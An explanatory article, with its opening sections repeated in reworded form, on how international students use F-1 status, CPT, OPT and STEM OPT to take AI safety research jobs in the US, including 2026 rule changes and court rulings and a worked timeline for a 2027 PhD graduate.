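# How International Students Move from F-1 Visas and OPT into US AI Safety Jobs

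## From a student visa to a job in AI safety

F-1 status allows foreigners to stay in the United States as full-time students. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets F-1 students work temporarily in the field they studied, usually just after they graduate. AI safety is the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. It is small, and much of it is in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its technical teams recruit mostly from computer science and machine learning. International students who earn a US doctorate and then join one of these teams usually start the job on OPT. Nobody has counted how many AI safety researchers came through the student-visa system.

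### A visa is not a status

A consular officer abroad issues an F-1 visa as a sticker in the student's passport. The visa only lets the student travel to a US airport or land border and ask to enter. F-1 status is the legal condition of being in the country as a student. It begins when a border officer admits the student or, according to Portland State University's *F-1 Immigration Status*, when US Citizenship and Immigration Services approves a change of status for someone who entered in another status.

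A student's visa can expire while their status remains valid. The border officer sets the length of stay and records it on a form called the I-94. The visa's expiry date doesn't affect the length of stay, according to the State Department's *What the Visa Expiration Date Means*, so a student can live, study and work lawfully for years on an expired visa. But WashU's *visa status stamps*, a guide for foreigners at Washington University in St. Louis, explains that anyone who leaves the US after their visa has expired must apply for a new one before coming back. A researcher in the second year of OPT who flies to Europe for a conference may get stuck there, even though they are still allowed to do their job in Berkeley.

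F-1 students have "D/S", for duration of status, on their I-94 instead of the date most visitors get. They may stay as long as they keep up their studies or the practical training that follows.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to end this arrangement in 2026. Its final rule of 17 July would have admitted students for a fixed period of no more than four years and required them to apply to the government for more time. Doctorates routinely take longer, as the American Council on Education, ACE (2026), pointed out, so many PhD students would have needed government approval to finish their degrees. Judge F. Dennis Saylor, in Massachusetts, postponed the rule on 14 September, the day before its start date, and struck it down on 16 November. He found it "arbitrary and capricious" and beyond the powers Congress had given the department, as Rahman (2026) reported in *Judge Strikes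 Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*. The rule never took effect, so duration of status remains in place. The government may still contest the ruling. The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026), an entry in a tracker of public disputes, lists the next step as unknown on 18 November, with an appeal against the September order still pending.

### Who decides what

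State Department consular officers decide visa applications, and people outside the United States generally cannot challenge a refusal in court, under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability. The exceptions are narrow, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026). Even when a refusal burdens an American citizen's constitutional rights, the officer needs only a reason that looks legitimate and is given in good faith. An officer may refuse a student visa applicant who has not shown a plan to leave the country afterwards, so a student who talks at the interview about a future career in San Francisco appears to give the officer a reason to refuse.

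At the border, US Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, decides whether to admit the student, and its officers can turn away a traveller who has a valid visa. After entry, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), also in DHS, issues OPT work permits and rules on employers' petitions for work visas. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) enforces the rules, and its Student and Exchange Visitor Program (SEVP) certifies the schools that may enrol F-1 students and runs SEVIS, the federal database with a record for each student.

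The official students meet is a designated school official (DSO), a university employee who keeps their SEVIS record up to date, authorises internships and recommends OPT. The DSO also issues the Form I-20, which supports the visa application and later serves as evidence of F-1 status. Schools have had to generate the form through SEVIS since August 2003, according to SEVP's *Supporting Statement 1653-0038*.

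The State Department controls the visa and DHS controls the status, so a student can lose one and keep the other. The Congressional Research Service explains that student status does not automatically end when the State Department revokes the visa of a student already in the country. The student may become deportable, but ICE decides whether to start removal proceedings. Either way, a student who leaves the country will need a new visa to return. If ICE instead terminates the SEVIS record, the student loses status, and an immigration court cannot review that decision.

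### The usual sequence

| Stage | Who has to agree | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for a degree | University, consulate, border officer | Full-time study in F-1 status |
| Curricular Practical Training (CPT) | DSO | Work during the degree, such as an internship, that forms part of the curriculum |
| OPT | DSO recommends, USCIS approves | Up to 12 months of work in the student's field at each level of higher education |
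| STEM OPT | DSO recommends, USCIS approves; the employer must use E-Verify, the federal system for checking the right to work | 24 more months for graduates in listed science, technology, engineering and mathematics fields |
| H-1B | USCIS, on the employer's petition; an annual cap applies to most employers | A job that needs a degree |
| O-1A | USCIS, on a petition; no cap | Work for people who can document extraordinary ability |
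| Green card | USCIS, or a consulate for applicants abroad | Permanent residence |

Hardly anyone passes through every row. A well-published PhD may go from OPT straight to an O-1A, and plenty of people never do CPT.

CPT is the easiest of these permissions to get, because the DSO grants it and the student needs no work permit from USCIS. The same rules appeared in ICE's 2008 guidance page, *Curricular Practical Training*. In August 2026, SEVP told universities in two messages to authorise CPT only for work required for graduation. Summer internships that a doctoral programme encourages but does not require would not have qualified, and Boston University (2026) paused some approvals while it reviewed its programmes. Judge Julia Kobick blocked the guidance on 17 November, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Restriction on Student Work Authorizations* (2026).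 Her order is a preliminary injunction, so it protects students only while the case continues.

OPT is the most important part of this route. The employer files no petition for it, and the government sets no limit on how many students may have it. The Congressional Research Service's *Optional Practical Training (OPT) for Foreign Students in the United States* (2024) describes OPT as a bridge that is typically faster and easier to get than an H-1B or a green card and gives students time to pursue either. A machine-learning graduate with the full 36 months can enter the H-1B lottery more than once before the permission runs out. OPT could become much more expensive, since DHS proposed in October 2026 to charge $70,000 for a student's first OPT recommendation.

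### What counts as an AI safety job

An AI safety job is paid work mainly aimed at reducing serious harm from AI systems. Under this definition, someone at Anthropic who tests whether the finished model deceives people has a safety job, but an engineer there who makes training runs faster does not, whatever the company's mission.

The best-known employers are the companies that build the most advanced models, especially Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all have safety teams. Other employers include non-profits such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping models under control even if they prove untrustworthy. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. Governments also hire, through Britain's AI Security Institute and the smaller Center for AI Standards and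 Innovation in the United States. Some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, which excludes anyone on a student work permit.

For an immigrant, the kind of employer can matter as much as the work. Universities and non-profit research organisations can file H-1B petitions outside the annual cap, and companies generally cannot, so the same person doing much the same research could face quite different odds at a Berkeley lab and at a company across the bay. DHS has proposed a $103,265 fee on H-1B petitions that could widen this gap because, as ACE noted, it would not apply to cap-exempt employers.

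The usual estimate, from September 2025, is that AI safety has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent jobs worldwide, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. An earlier version of the count, from 2022, came to 400. The 2025 figure is based on informed guesses, drawn from websites and other public information, of how many people work on safety at each of a little over a hundred organisations.

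The result estimates the number of staff at known safety organisations, not the number of people doing safety work. A professor who spends half the week on alignment and half on ordinary machine learning may not appear, and the list includes few Chinese institutes. Individual entries are also unreliable. The list counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where one of its own members would have put 18. It counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, which some readers thought was far too low. Other errors inflate the total. One version of the list includes the training organisation Apart Research twice, and it counts 25 people at a Cambridge institute with a broad remit in AI ethics, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks in question. On balance the number is probably too low, and I would not rely on it for anything more precise than "one or two thousand".

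## From a student visa to a job in AI safety

Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students in the United States work temporarily in the field they studied, usually just after they graduate. It is available to students with F-1 status, which allows them to be in the country to study full-time. AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is small. Its technical side recruits mostly from computer science and machine learning, and much of the field is in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who comes from abroad for an American doctorate and then joins a safety team there will usually start the job on OPT. Nobody has counted how many AI safety researchers came through the student-visa system.

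### A visa is not a status

An F-1 visa is a passport sticker, issued by a consular officer abroad, that only lets the holder travel to a US airport or land border and ask to enter. F-1 status is the legal condition of being in the country as a student. It begins when a border officer admits the traveller or, according to Portland State University's *F-1 Immigration Status*, when US Citizenship and Immigration Services approves a change of status for someone who entered in a different status.

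A visa's expiry date does not affect how long a student may stay in the US, according to the State Department's *What the Visa Expiration Date Means*. The border officer sets the length of stay and records it on a form called the I-94, so a student can live, study and work lawfully for years after the visa expires. But anyone who leaves the country after their visa expires must apply for a new one before coming back, according to *visa status stamps*, a guide for foreigners at Washington University in St. Louis. A researcher in the second year of OPT who flies to Europe for a conference with an expired visa may get stuck there, even though they are still entitled to work at their job in Berkeley.

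F-1 students get the letters "D/S", for duration of status, on their I-94 instead of the date most visitors get. This means they may stay as long as they keep up their studies or the practical training that follows.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to end this arrangement in 2026. Its final rule of 17 July would have admitted students for a fixed period of no more than four years and required them to apply to the government for more time. The American Council on Education (ACE, 2026) pointed out that doctorates routinely take longer, so many PhD students would have needed government approval to finish their degrees. Judge F. Dennis Saylor, in Massachusetts, postponed the rule on 14 September, the day before its start date, and struck it down on 16 November. He found it "arbitrary and capricious" and beyond the powers that Congress had given the department, as Rahman (2026)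 reported in *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*. The rule never took effect, and duration of status remains in place. The government may still contest the ruling. *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026), an entry in The Dispute Index's tracker of public disputes, lists the government's next step as unknown on 18 November, with an appeal against the September order still pending.

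### Who decides what

Consular officers, who work for the State Department, decide visa applications. Under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability, people outside the United States generally cannot challenge a refusal in court. The exceptions are narrow, according to *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026), a legal overview from the Congressional Research Service. An officer may refuse applicants who have not shown that they plan to leave the country after their studies, so a student who talks at the interview about a future career in San Francisco appears to give the officer a reason to refuse.

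At the border, officers of US Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, decide whether to admit the student, and they can turn away a traveller with a valid visa. Once the student is in the country, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), also part of DHS, issues OPT work permits and rules on employers' petitions for work visas. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) enforces immigration law. Its Student and Exchange Visitor Program (SEVP) certifies the schools that may enrol F-1 students and runs SEVIS, the federal database with a record for each student.

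The official students meet is the designated school official (DSO), a university employee who keeps their SEVIS record up to date, authorises internships and recommends OPT. The DSO also issues the Form I-20, which supports the visa application and later serves as evidence of F-1 status. Schools have had to generate the form through SEVIS since August 2003, according to SEVP's *Supporting Statement 1653-0038*.

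The State Department controls the visa and DHS controls the status, so a student can lose one and keep the other. If the State Department revokes the visa of a student who is already in the country, student status does not automatically end, according to the Congressional Research Service. The student may become deportable, but ICE decides whether to start removal proceedings. The more immediate effect is that a student who leaves the country needs a new visa to return. If ICE instead terminates the SEVIS record, the student loses status, and an immigration court cannot review that decision.

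### The usual sequence

| Stage | Who has to agree | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for a degree | University, consulate, border officer | Full-time study in F-1 status |
| Curricular Practical Training (CPT) | DSO | Work during the degree, such as an internship, that forms part of the curriculum |
| OPT | DSO recommends, USCIS approves | Up to 12 months of work in the student's field at each level of higher education |
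| STEM OPT | DSO recommends, USCIS approves; the employer must use E-Verify, the federal system for checking the right to work | 24 more months for graduates in listed science, technology, engineering and mathematics fields |
| H-1B | USCIS, on the employer's petition; an annual cap applies to most employers | A job that needs a degree |
| O-1A | USCIS, on a petition; no cap | Work for people who can document extraordinary ability |
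| Green card | USCIS, or a consulate for applicants abroad | Permanent residence |

Hardly anyone passes through every row. A well-published PhD may go from OPT straight to an O-1A, and plenty of people never do CPT.

CPT involves the least paperwork, because the DSO grants it and the student needs no work permit from USCIS. ICE's *Curricular Practical Training*, a guidance page from 2008, describes the same arrangement. In August 2026, however, SEVP sent universities two messages telling them to authorise CPT only for work required for graduation. Summer internships that a doctoral programme encourages but does not require would not have qualified, and Boston University (2026) paused some approvals while it reviewed its programmes. The Harvard Crimson's *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Restriction on Student Work Authorizations* (2026) reports that Judge Julia Kobick blocked the guidance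 on 17 November. Her order is a preliminary injunction, so it protects students only while the case continues.

OPT is the main step between a student visa and a job in AI safety. The employer doesn't have to file a petition for it, and the government doesn't limit how many students may have it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Optional Practical Training (OPT) for Foreign Students in the United States* (2024), describes OPT as a bridge that is typically faster and easier to get than an H-1B or a green card and gives students time to pursue either. A machine-learning graduate with the full 36 months can enter the H-1B lottery more than once before the permission expires. OPT may become much more expensive, since DHS proposed in October 2026 to charge $70,000 for a student's first OPT recommendation.

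### What counts as an AI safety job

An AI safety job is paid work mainly aimed at reducing serious harm from AI systems. By this definition, an engineer at Anthropic who tests whether a finished model deceives people has a safety job, but one who makes training runs faster does not, whatever the company's mission.

The best-known employers are the companies that build the most advanced models, especially Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all have safety staff. Non-profit employers include METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping models under control even if they prove untrustworthy. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. Britain's AI Security Institute and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation hire for government work. Some government jobs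 require citizenship or a security clearance, so they are not open to people on a student's work permit.

For an immigrant, the kind of employer can matter as much as the work. Universities and non-profit research organisations can file H-1B petitions outside the annual cap, and companies generally cannot, so the same person doing much the same research could face quite different odds depending on the employer. DHS has proposed a $103,265 fee on H-1B petitions that could widen this gap because, as ACE noted, cap-exempt employers would not have to pay it.

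The usual estimate of the number of AI safety jobs worldwide, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. An earlier version of the estimate, from 2022, was 400. The 2025 figure is based on a list of a little over a hundred organisations and an informed guess, from each one's website and other public information, at how many people there work on safety.

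The result is an estimate of staff at known safety organisations, not of everyone doing safety work. It may miss a professor who splits the week between alignment and ordinary machine learning, and the list includes few Chinese institutes. Individual entries are also unreliable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 people, but one of its members would have put 18. Other errors inflate the total. One version of the list includes the training organisation Apart Research twice, and a Cambridge institute that works broadly on AI ethics is counted as 25 people, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks in question. On balance the estimate is probably too low, and it is only precise enough to support "one or two thousand".

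Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The 2025 data imply that technical staff grow by about 21% a year, but that rate is not much help in estimating the 2026 total. The calculation assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so it includes new organisations but misses the growth of old ones. Research fellowships, the usual way in for newcomers, give a better indication. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were on course to complete one in 2026, about twice the 2025 workforce, but nobody knows how many of them will find safety jobs.

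### A small field inside a large system

AI safety is a small field with no immigration channel of its own. Its employers hire through the same student-visa system as banks and software companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that 344,686 people had permission to work on OPT in 2023. If every AI safety worker in the world had been among them, they would have made up about a third of one per cent. Members of Congress who want to cut back OPT cite American graduates' wages and jobs, or Chinese espionage, but the outcome of that debate will apply to AI safety employers too.

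Small AI safety organisations are less able than large companies to absorb the loss of a researcher. Experienced researchers are scarce, and organisations without enough of them to supervise beginners look for people who can work alone from the start. When a ten-person group loses one such researcher to an expired work permit, it loses a tenth of its staff and possibly the only person who could have trained the next hire. The field's jobs cluster in the Bay Area and London, so for a researcher who cannot stay in California, the obvious alternative is London, where they would face UK visa rules and usually have to join another team.

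The field does not depend entirely on student visas. Some of its US staff are citizens, and others arrive with foreign degrees and go straight onto a work visa. No official dataset identifies safety researchers by visa status, so the records do not show how large each group is. The government's OPT data can be broken down by country, degree subject and employer. They show that 27% of those with OPT in 2023 had majored in computer science and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the largest employers, but they do not distinguish safety researchers from other employees at the same company.

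Even AI developers in general are hard to find in the data. CSET (2026), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, had to train a classifier to identify AI development roles in American job postings from 2010 to early 2026, and then used employee profiles to estimate the workforce separately. Safety work is a small part of AI development and is less clearly defined.

Most of the evidence on this route therefore concerns wider groups, either people with AI doctorates or STEM graduates as a whole. It fits some safety workers much better than others. A study of AI PhDs covers a researcher with an American PhD in machine learning, but it cannot show whether people drawn to safety are more eager than their classmates to stay in the Bay Area. A policy analyst whose degree is not on the STEM list gets 12 months of OPT, compared with 36 for the machine-learning graduate, so figures for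 STEM graduates will overstate the analyst's chances. A self-taught researcher who entered the field through a fellowship and has no American degree does not appear in the student records.

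## What the OPT and STEM OPT rules allow in safety work

During the first 12 months of OPT, a graduate can do almost any kind of AI safety research in their field, including unpaid work and, less certainly, research on a personal grant. The 24-month STEM extension is much stricter because it requires an employer that uses E-Verify, hires the graduate as a real employee and trains them under a written plan. A graduate whose funding arrangement was allowed during the first 12 months may have to change it or stop work when the extension begins.

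The rules are in a federal regulation, 8 CFR 214.2(f). NAFSA, the professional association for international-education staff, publishes a reference copy, *8 CFR 214.2(f)*, with the text in force since January 2025. Paragraph (f)(10) covers practical training, (f)(11) applications and (f)(12) reporting. None of them lists the kinds of job that count during initial OPT. The fullest official list is in policy guidance that SEVP issued in 2010, which the government can generally change more easily than a regulation.

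### CPT, OPT and STEM OPT compared

| | CPT | Initial OPT after graduation | STEM OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Students with one academic year of full-time study, or less if a graduate programme requires immediate training | Students with one academic year of full-time study | Graduates already on post-completion OPT, with a listed US degree and a qualifying employer |
| What work | Training that is an integral part of the curriculum | Work directly related to the major | Work directly related to the STEM degree |
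| Length | The DSO sets it for each placement | 12 months at each higher level of education | 24 months, at most twice in a lifetime |
| When to apply | Before the work starts | From 90 days before the programme end date to 60 days after it, and within 30 days of the DSO's recommendation | In the last 90 days of OPT, and within 60 days of the DSO's recommendation |
| Minimum hours | None | 20 a week | 20 a week |
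| Unemployment limit | None | 90 days | 150 days in total, including days used during initial OPT |
| Reporting | Changes of name and address | Changes of name, address and employer, and any break in work | The same, plus a check every six months and two self-evaluations |

Under paragraph (f)(10)(i), a student who has had a year or more of full-time CPT is ineligible for OPT after graduation. Full-time means more than 20 hours a week. Eleven months of full-time CPT doesn't affect eligibility, and neither does any amount of part-time CPT. A doctoral student could reach the limit with four full-time summer internships of three months each, though few would do so by accident. The student would also lose access to STEM OPT, because it can only extend a period of OPT, and so could lose three years of work permission in total.

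The regulation is less clear about which internships qualify for CPT. Its definition covers internships and cooperative education, then ends with "any other type of required internship or practicum", so it is arguable whether every placement must be a degree requirement. For now, Judge Kobick's injunction blocks the strict reading in SEVP's August messages, one of which prompted NAFSA's *New SEVIS Broadcast Message Sends Stern CPT Warning* (2026).

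Students can also use OPT before they graduate, for up to 20 hours a week in term and full-time in vacations, under paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(A). USCIS deducts this time from their 12 months, so students who expect to want a US job after graduating have a good reason to use CPT instead. Doctoral students who have finished everything except the thesis may work full-time on OPT even in term.

Graduates can apply for initial OPT without a job offer. But once the period starts, paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(E) makes F-1 status depend on employment. Every day without qualifying work, including weekends, counts towards the 90-day unemployment limit. SEVP's guidance sets a minimum of 20 hours a week, so a graduate whose only job is ten hours a week at a safety group counts as unemployed. During initial OPT, graduates can combine part-time jobs to reach 20 hours, provided each one relates to their degree. They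 report their employers through an online SEVP portal or to the DSO, normally within ten days of a change. A graduate who forgets to report a job may look unemployed in SEVIS.

### The conditions for STEM OPT

The current extension dates from DHS's *Improving and Expanding Training Opportunities for F-1 Nonimmigrant Students With STEM Degrees* (2016), a final rule that replaced an earlier 17-month version. Its conditions are in paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(C). Graduates must still be in a valid period of post-completion OPT when they apply, according to USCIS's *Optional Practical Training Extension for STEM Students (STEM OPT)* (2026). Someone whose OPT expires in June cannot apply in July after finding a suitable employer, even though they may still be in the country lawfully.

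STEM OPT requires a bachelor's, master's or doctorate from an accredited American university, in a field on DHS's STEM list. The list uses numerical subject codes, and the code on the student's record determines whether the degree counts, regardless of its name. Computer science, mathematics, statistics and engineering are on the list. Philosophy and law are not, though people also enter AI governance from those fields.

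Some governance researchers can get the extension through an older degree. For example, someone might earn a mathematics degree from an American university, then a master's in public policy, and start OPT on the basis of the master's. Under paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(C)(3), they can base the extension on the mathematics degree if they earned it within the ten years before the DSO's recommendation and have not already used it for an extension. The university that awarded it must also be accredited and SEVP-certified at the time of the recommendation. The job must then relate directly to mathematics. Forecasting the growth of computing power would probably qualify, but writing briefings for congressional staff probably would not. Mathematics degrees from foreign universities do not count.

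Graduates can get up to two STEM OPT extensions, the second after earning a STEM degree at a higher level, according to Dartmouth's *About STEM Optional Practical Training (OPT)*. Someone who works for three years after a master's could therefore work for another three after a PhD.

Under paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(C)(5), the employer must be enrolled in E-Verify and have a federal tax number. Enrolment is free, but the employer must sign an agreement with the government and then check new hires in general, including US citizens. This is routine for a large AI company, but a small research group may not have heard of E-Verify until its first OPT employee asks for the company identification number, which the application requires.

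Next, the graduate and the employer complete Form I-983, the training plan. Under paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(C)(7), they must set out:

- what the graduate will learn, and how the work will teach it
- how the training relates to the qualifying degree
- how the employer will supervise and evaluate the graduate

An employer can use its ordinary management practices for supervision and evaluation, so a weekly meeting with a research lead and an annual review may be enough. Someone with authority to sign for the employer must sign the form. The graduate then takes it to the DSO, who can recommend the extension in SEVIS and issue a new I-20. The graduate must have the new I-20 before applying to USCIS for a work permit on Form I-765.

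Unpaid work does not qualify. Paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(C)(8) requires duties, hours and pay in line with those of similar American workers in the same area. The comparison starts with the employer's own staff, so if a non-profit pays all its researchers much less than Anthropic would, it can pay an OPT researcher the same low salary. An employer with two or fewer comparable American employees must still attest that its terms match those of similar workers in the area. Such an employer would find very low pay harder to defend because it cannot point to its own payroll.

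By signing the plan, the employer also attests under paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(C)(10) that it has the staff and resources to train the graduate, and that the graduate will not replace an American worker. DHS may visit the workplace to check. If the graduate leaves or loses the job, the employer must tell the DSO within five business days.

Graduates on STEM OPT have more to report than during initial OPT. They must confirm their address and employment every six months, and write a self-evaluation after 12 months and another at the end, both signed by the employer. A significant reduction in hours requires an amended training plan, as does a pay cut that isn't due to shorter hours. A graduate who changes employer must give the DSO a new I-983 within ten days of starting, and the new employer must meet the same conditions as the old one. These duties are not difficult, but missing one can put a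 researcher's immigration status at risk.

### Four ways to get paid for safety research

| Arrangement | Initial OPT | STEM OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried job at a company | Fits, under (f)(10)(ii)(A) | Fits with E-Verify and a training plan, under (f)(10)(ii)(C)(5) and (7) |
| Job at a ten-person non-profit | Fits, under (f)(10)(ii)(A) | Fits if the group also has the staff to provide training, under (f)(10)(ii)(C)(5), (7) and (10) |
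| Stipend paid through a third party | Probably fits, under (f)(10)(ii)(A) and SEVP's 2010 guidance | Doubtful unless one organisation both employs and trains the researcher, under (f)(10)(ii)(C)(7) |
| Independent research on a grant | Doubtful, under (f)(10)(ii)(A) and the guidance on self-employment | Does not fit, under (f)(10)(ii)(C)(7) |

A salaried company job is the easy case. The graduate has to show that the work relates directly to their major, whether or not it counts as safety work. A machine-learning PhD who joins an interpretability team can do this in a sentence or two. A physicist who does the same work needs a better explanation, perhaps that the job uses the statistical methods of their thesis.

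A ten-person non-profit can employ someone on the same terms, because the regulation sets no minimum employer size and gives no preference to companies. The group does not need E-Verify during initial OPT, so it can hire first and enrol later, as long as it enrols before the researcher applies for the extension. Supervision may be harder, because the employer will struggle to attest that it can train a researcher if nobody else in the group understands their subject. A founder on OPT cannot sign as their own employer. They need a real employment relationship with the organisation and somebody else there who can supervise them.

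Some small groups have no legal entity of their own and operate as projects of a fiscal sponsor, a larger charity that receives their donations and runs their payroll. DHS's 2016 rule requires the organisation that signs the training plan to be the one that employs and trains the graduate. If the project is legally part of the sponsor and its research lead is on the sponsor's staff, the sponsor can plausibly sign, using its own tax and E-Verify numbers. If the sponsor only processes payments for a separate organisation, it probably cannot sign. Job advertisements rarely explain which arrangement applies, so an applicant on OPT should ask early.

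Research fellowships commonly pay a stipend, and the organisation paying it may not be the one where the fellow's supervisor works. SEVP's 2010 guidance allows contract work, work through an agency and unpaid work of at least 20 hours a week during initial OPT, if it complies with labour law. A supervised full-time fellowship in the graduate's field ought to qualify too, although the guidance does not mention this arrangement. The fellow should get a letter stating the hours, dates, duties and supervisor, since the organisation paying the stipend may know little about the work.

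The same fellowship probably wouldn't qualify for STEM OPT. The regulation doesn't rule out stipends, and Form I-983 has space for pay other than a salary, but the payer doesn't train the fellow, and the host trains them without employing them. The simplest remedy is for the funder to give the money to the host, which then hires the researcher onto its payroll. If the payer does run the training and employ the fellow, it could sign the training plan itself, even if some of the work takes place elsewhere.

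Independent research on a grant fits the rules least well. SEVP's guidance lets graduates on initial OPT be self-employed if they work full-time, hold any necessary business licences and are actively engaged in a business related to their degree. A person who receives $80,000 to study deceptive behaviour in language models does not obviously have a business. They are not clearly a contractor either, since the funder may not be buying any service from them. A DSO could reasonably accept or refuse the arrangement. Anyone who relies on it should keep the grant agreement, evidence of their hours and their research, and get the DSO's view in writing before their days of unemployment start to count.

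The rules are much clearer for STEM OPT. DHS ruled out sole proprietorships in 2016 because the extension depends on an employer that can train and evaluate the graduate. Setting up a one-person company doesn't solve this, because the graduate would be supervising themselves. A university or non-profit could take over the grant and employ the researcher, but it would have to provide real supervision, which defeats part of the purpose for people who wanted to work alone.

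### From a May 2027 defence to June 2030

Take a computer science PhD student who defends on 14 May 2027. Their I-20 has a programme end date of 21 May, and they want to start a salaried safety job on 1 July. The OPT deadlines run from the programme end date, not from the defence or the graduation ceremony. If USCIS approves everything on time, the dates are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February 2027 | First day to apply to USCIS for OPT |
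| 14 May 2027 | Thesis defence |
| 21 May 2027 | Programme end date |
| 1 July 2027 | OPT and the job start |
| 20 July 2027 | Last day on which the student could have applied for OPT |
| 1 April 2028 | First day to apply for STEM OPT |
| 30 June 2028 | Initial OPT ends; last day to apply for STEM OPT |
| 1 July 2028 | STEM OPT starts |
| 10 July 2029 | Last day for the DSO to receive the 12-month self-evaluation |
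| 30 June 2030 | Last day of STEM OPT |
| 29 August 2030 | Last day of the 60-day grace period |

The student should apply early in the 2027 window, because they cannot start work until USCIS approves the permit and its start date arrives. If approval came on 1 September, they would lose two months' pay and some of their OPT, because paragraph (f)(10)(ii)(A)(3) requires them to finish initial OPT within 14 months of completing their studies. They would have less than 11 months left. A hold on applications from the student's country could cause a much longer delay. The proposed $70,000 fee could also apply, and under DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) any subsequent OPT would cost another $30,000.

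Under paragraph (f)(6)(iii)(C), a student who has met every requirement but stays enrolled for administrative reasons has completed the course, so delaying the end date on paper does not help. The student must take some other step to keep their status. A student who needs more time for research can ask the DSO to extend the programme, but only before the end date passes.

If the job fell through and the student found no other, they would reach their 90th day of unemployment on 28 September 2027. If they instead spent 40 days between jobs during the first year, they would have 110 days left for the whole of STEM OPT, because the limit rises from 90 to 150 days but the 40 days still count.

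The 2028 application is less risky for someone already working. If the student applies before 30 June and USCIS has not decided by then, their work permission continues automatically for up to 180 days, until 27 December. The 24-month extension still starts on 1 July 2028, however long USCIS takes. After 30 June 2030 the student must stop working unless they have another work permission. They then have 60 days to leave the US, change status or transfer to a new course.

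### The fixed admission rule

This timetable assumes that duration of status continues. DHS's *Establishing a Fixed Time Period of Admission and an Extension of Stay* (2026), which set an effective date of 15 September 2026, would have added a separate approval at several stages, but Judge Saylor struck it down in November 2026.

The four-year maximum applied to each admission, not to a student's total time in the country. A student whose I-20 ended sooner would have been admitted only until that date, and everyone would have had 30 days afterwards to leave or make other arrangements. NAFSA's *DHS Final Rule on Duration of Status Will Go Into Effect* (2026) explains the terms and sharply criticises them. NAFSA was one of the organisations that sued to stop the rule, so its predictions of harm are less reliable than its account of the terms, which quotes the regulatory text at length.

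A student who began a six-year PhD on 1 September 2027 would have had permission to stay until 30 September 2031, with two years of research still to do. Before that date they would have needed a recommendation and a new I-20 from the DSO. They would then have filed Form I-539, an application to extend their stay, with USCIS, paid a fee, given fingerprints and possibly attended an interview. Alternatively, they could have left the country and asked a border officer for a new period of admission, for which they would have needed a valid visa.

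If a PhD student's research takes longer than the I-20 allows, the DSO can currently extend the programme without an application to USCIS. Paragraph (f)(7)(iii) allows this for compelling academic or medical reasons, which include unexpected research problems and a change of research topic. The student must apply to the DSO before the I-20's end date.

The Dispute Index reports that DHS defended fixed dates as regular opportunities for immigration officers to check that students were following the rules. But schools already report on students through SEVIS. Judge Saylor found that DHS had not properly considered using its existing SEVIS enforcement powers as a less burdensome alternative, according to NAFSA (2026).

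The rule would also have made it harder for students to change subjects, as people who move into AI safety from other fields may need to do, or to change universities. Graduate students could not have changed their major during a degree, and could have moved to another university only with SEVP's permission in exceptional circumstances. When commenters asked about students whose supervisors change universities, DHS replied that these students should consider J-1 visas, a separate category for exchange visitors. Anyone who completed a degree after the rule took effect could not have returned in F-1 status for another at the same or a lower level, so someone with a new physics PhD could not have taken a master's in machine learning. The court held that these restrictions on academic mobility exceeded DHS's powers.

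The main change for OPT was that graduates whose admission ended with their degree would have had to apply for a longer stay as well as a work permit, and USCIS would have had to approve both before they could start work. *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that someone could have held a valid work permit and still been unable to start. DHS promised that the two cases "will be adjudicated together" but set no deadline in the regulation. STEM OPT applicants would have kept the automatic 180-day extension, which covered permission to work but not permission to stay.

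Students already in the country under duration of status could have stayed until the end date of their current programme or OPT, but no later than 14 November 2030, according to Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Information on the Elimination of Duration of Status* (2026). Those who applied for OPT or STEM OPT by 18 March 2027 would not have needed the second application. They would also have kept the 60-day grace period, according to UC Merced's *I am a current F-1 student and want to file for OPT*. Students who travelled abroad and came back after 15 September 2026 could have lost these protections, because they would generally have received a fixed date at the border.

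The student who defends in May 2027 would have had less than four weeks, from 20 February to 18 March, to apply for OPT under the easier terms. A classmate whose programme ends in late June could not have applied in time, because USCIS would not yet have accepted the application. Even the May graduate would probably have needed to extend their stay when they applied for STEM OPT in 2028. That extension would have shortened their final grace period to 30 days, so it would have ended on 30 July 2030 instead of 29 August.

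None of this applies while the November judgment stands. The appeal against the September order may become moot, according to NAFSA, but the government can separately appeal the final judgment. It ordinarily has 60 days, until 15 January 2027, which is about five weeks before the May graduate can apply for OPT. If a higher court revived the rule, DHS would have to decide how to handle transition dates that had already passed.

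## Work visas and green cards after OPT ends

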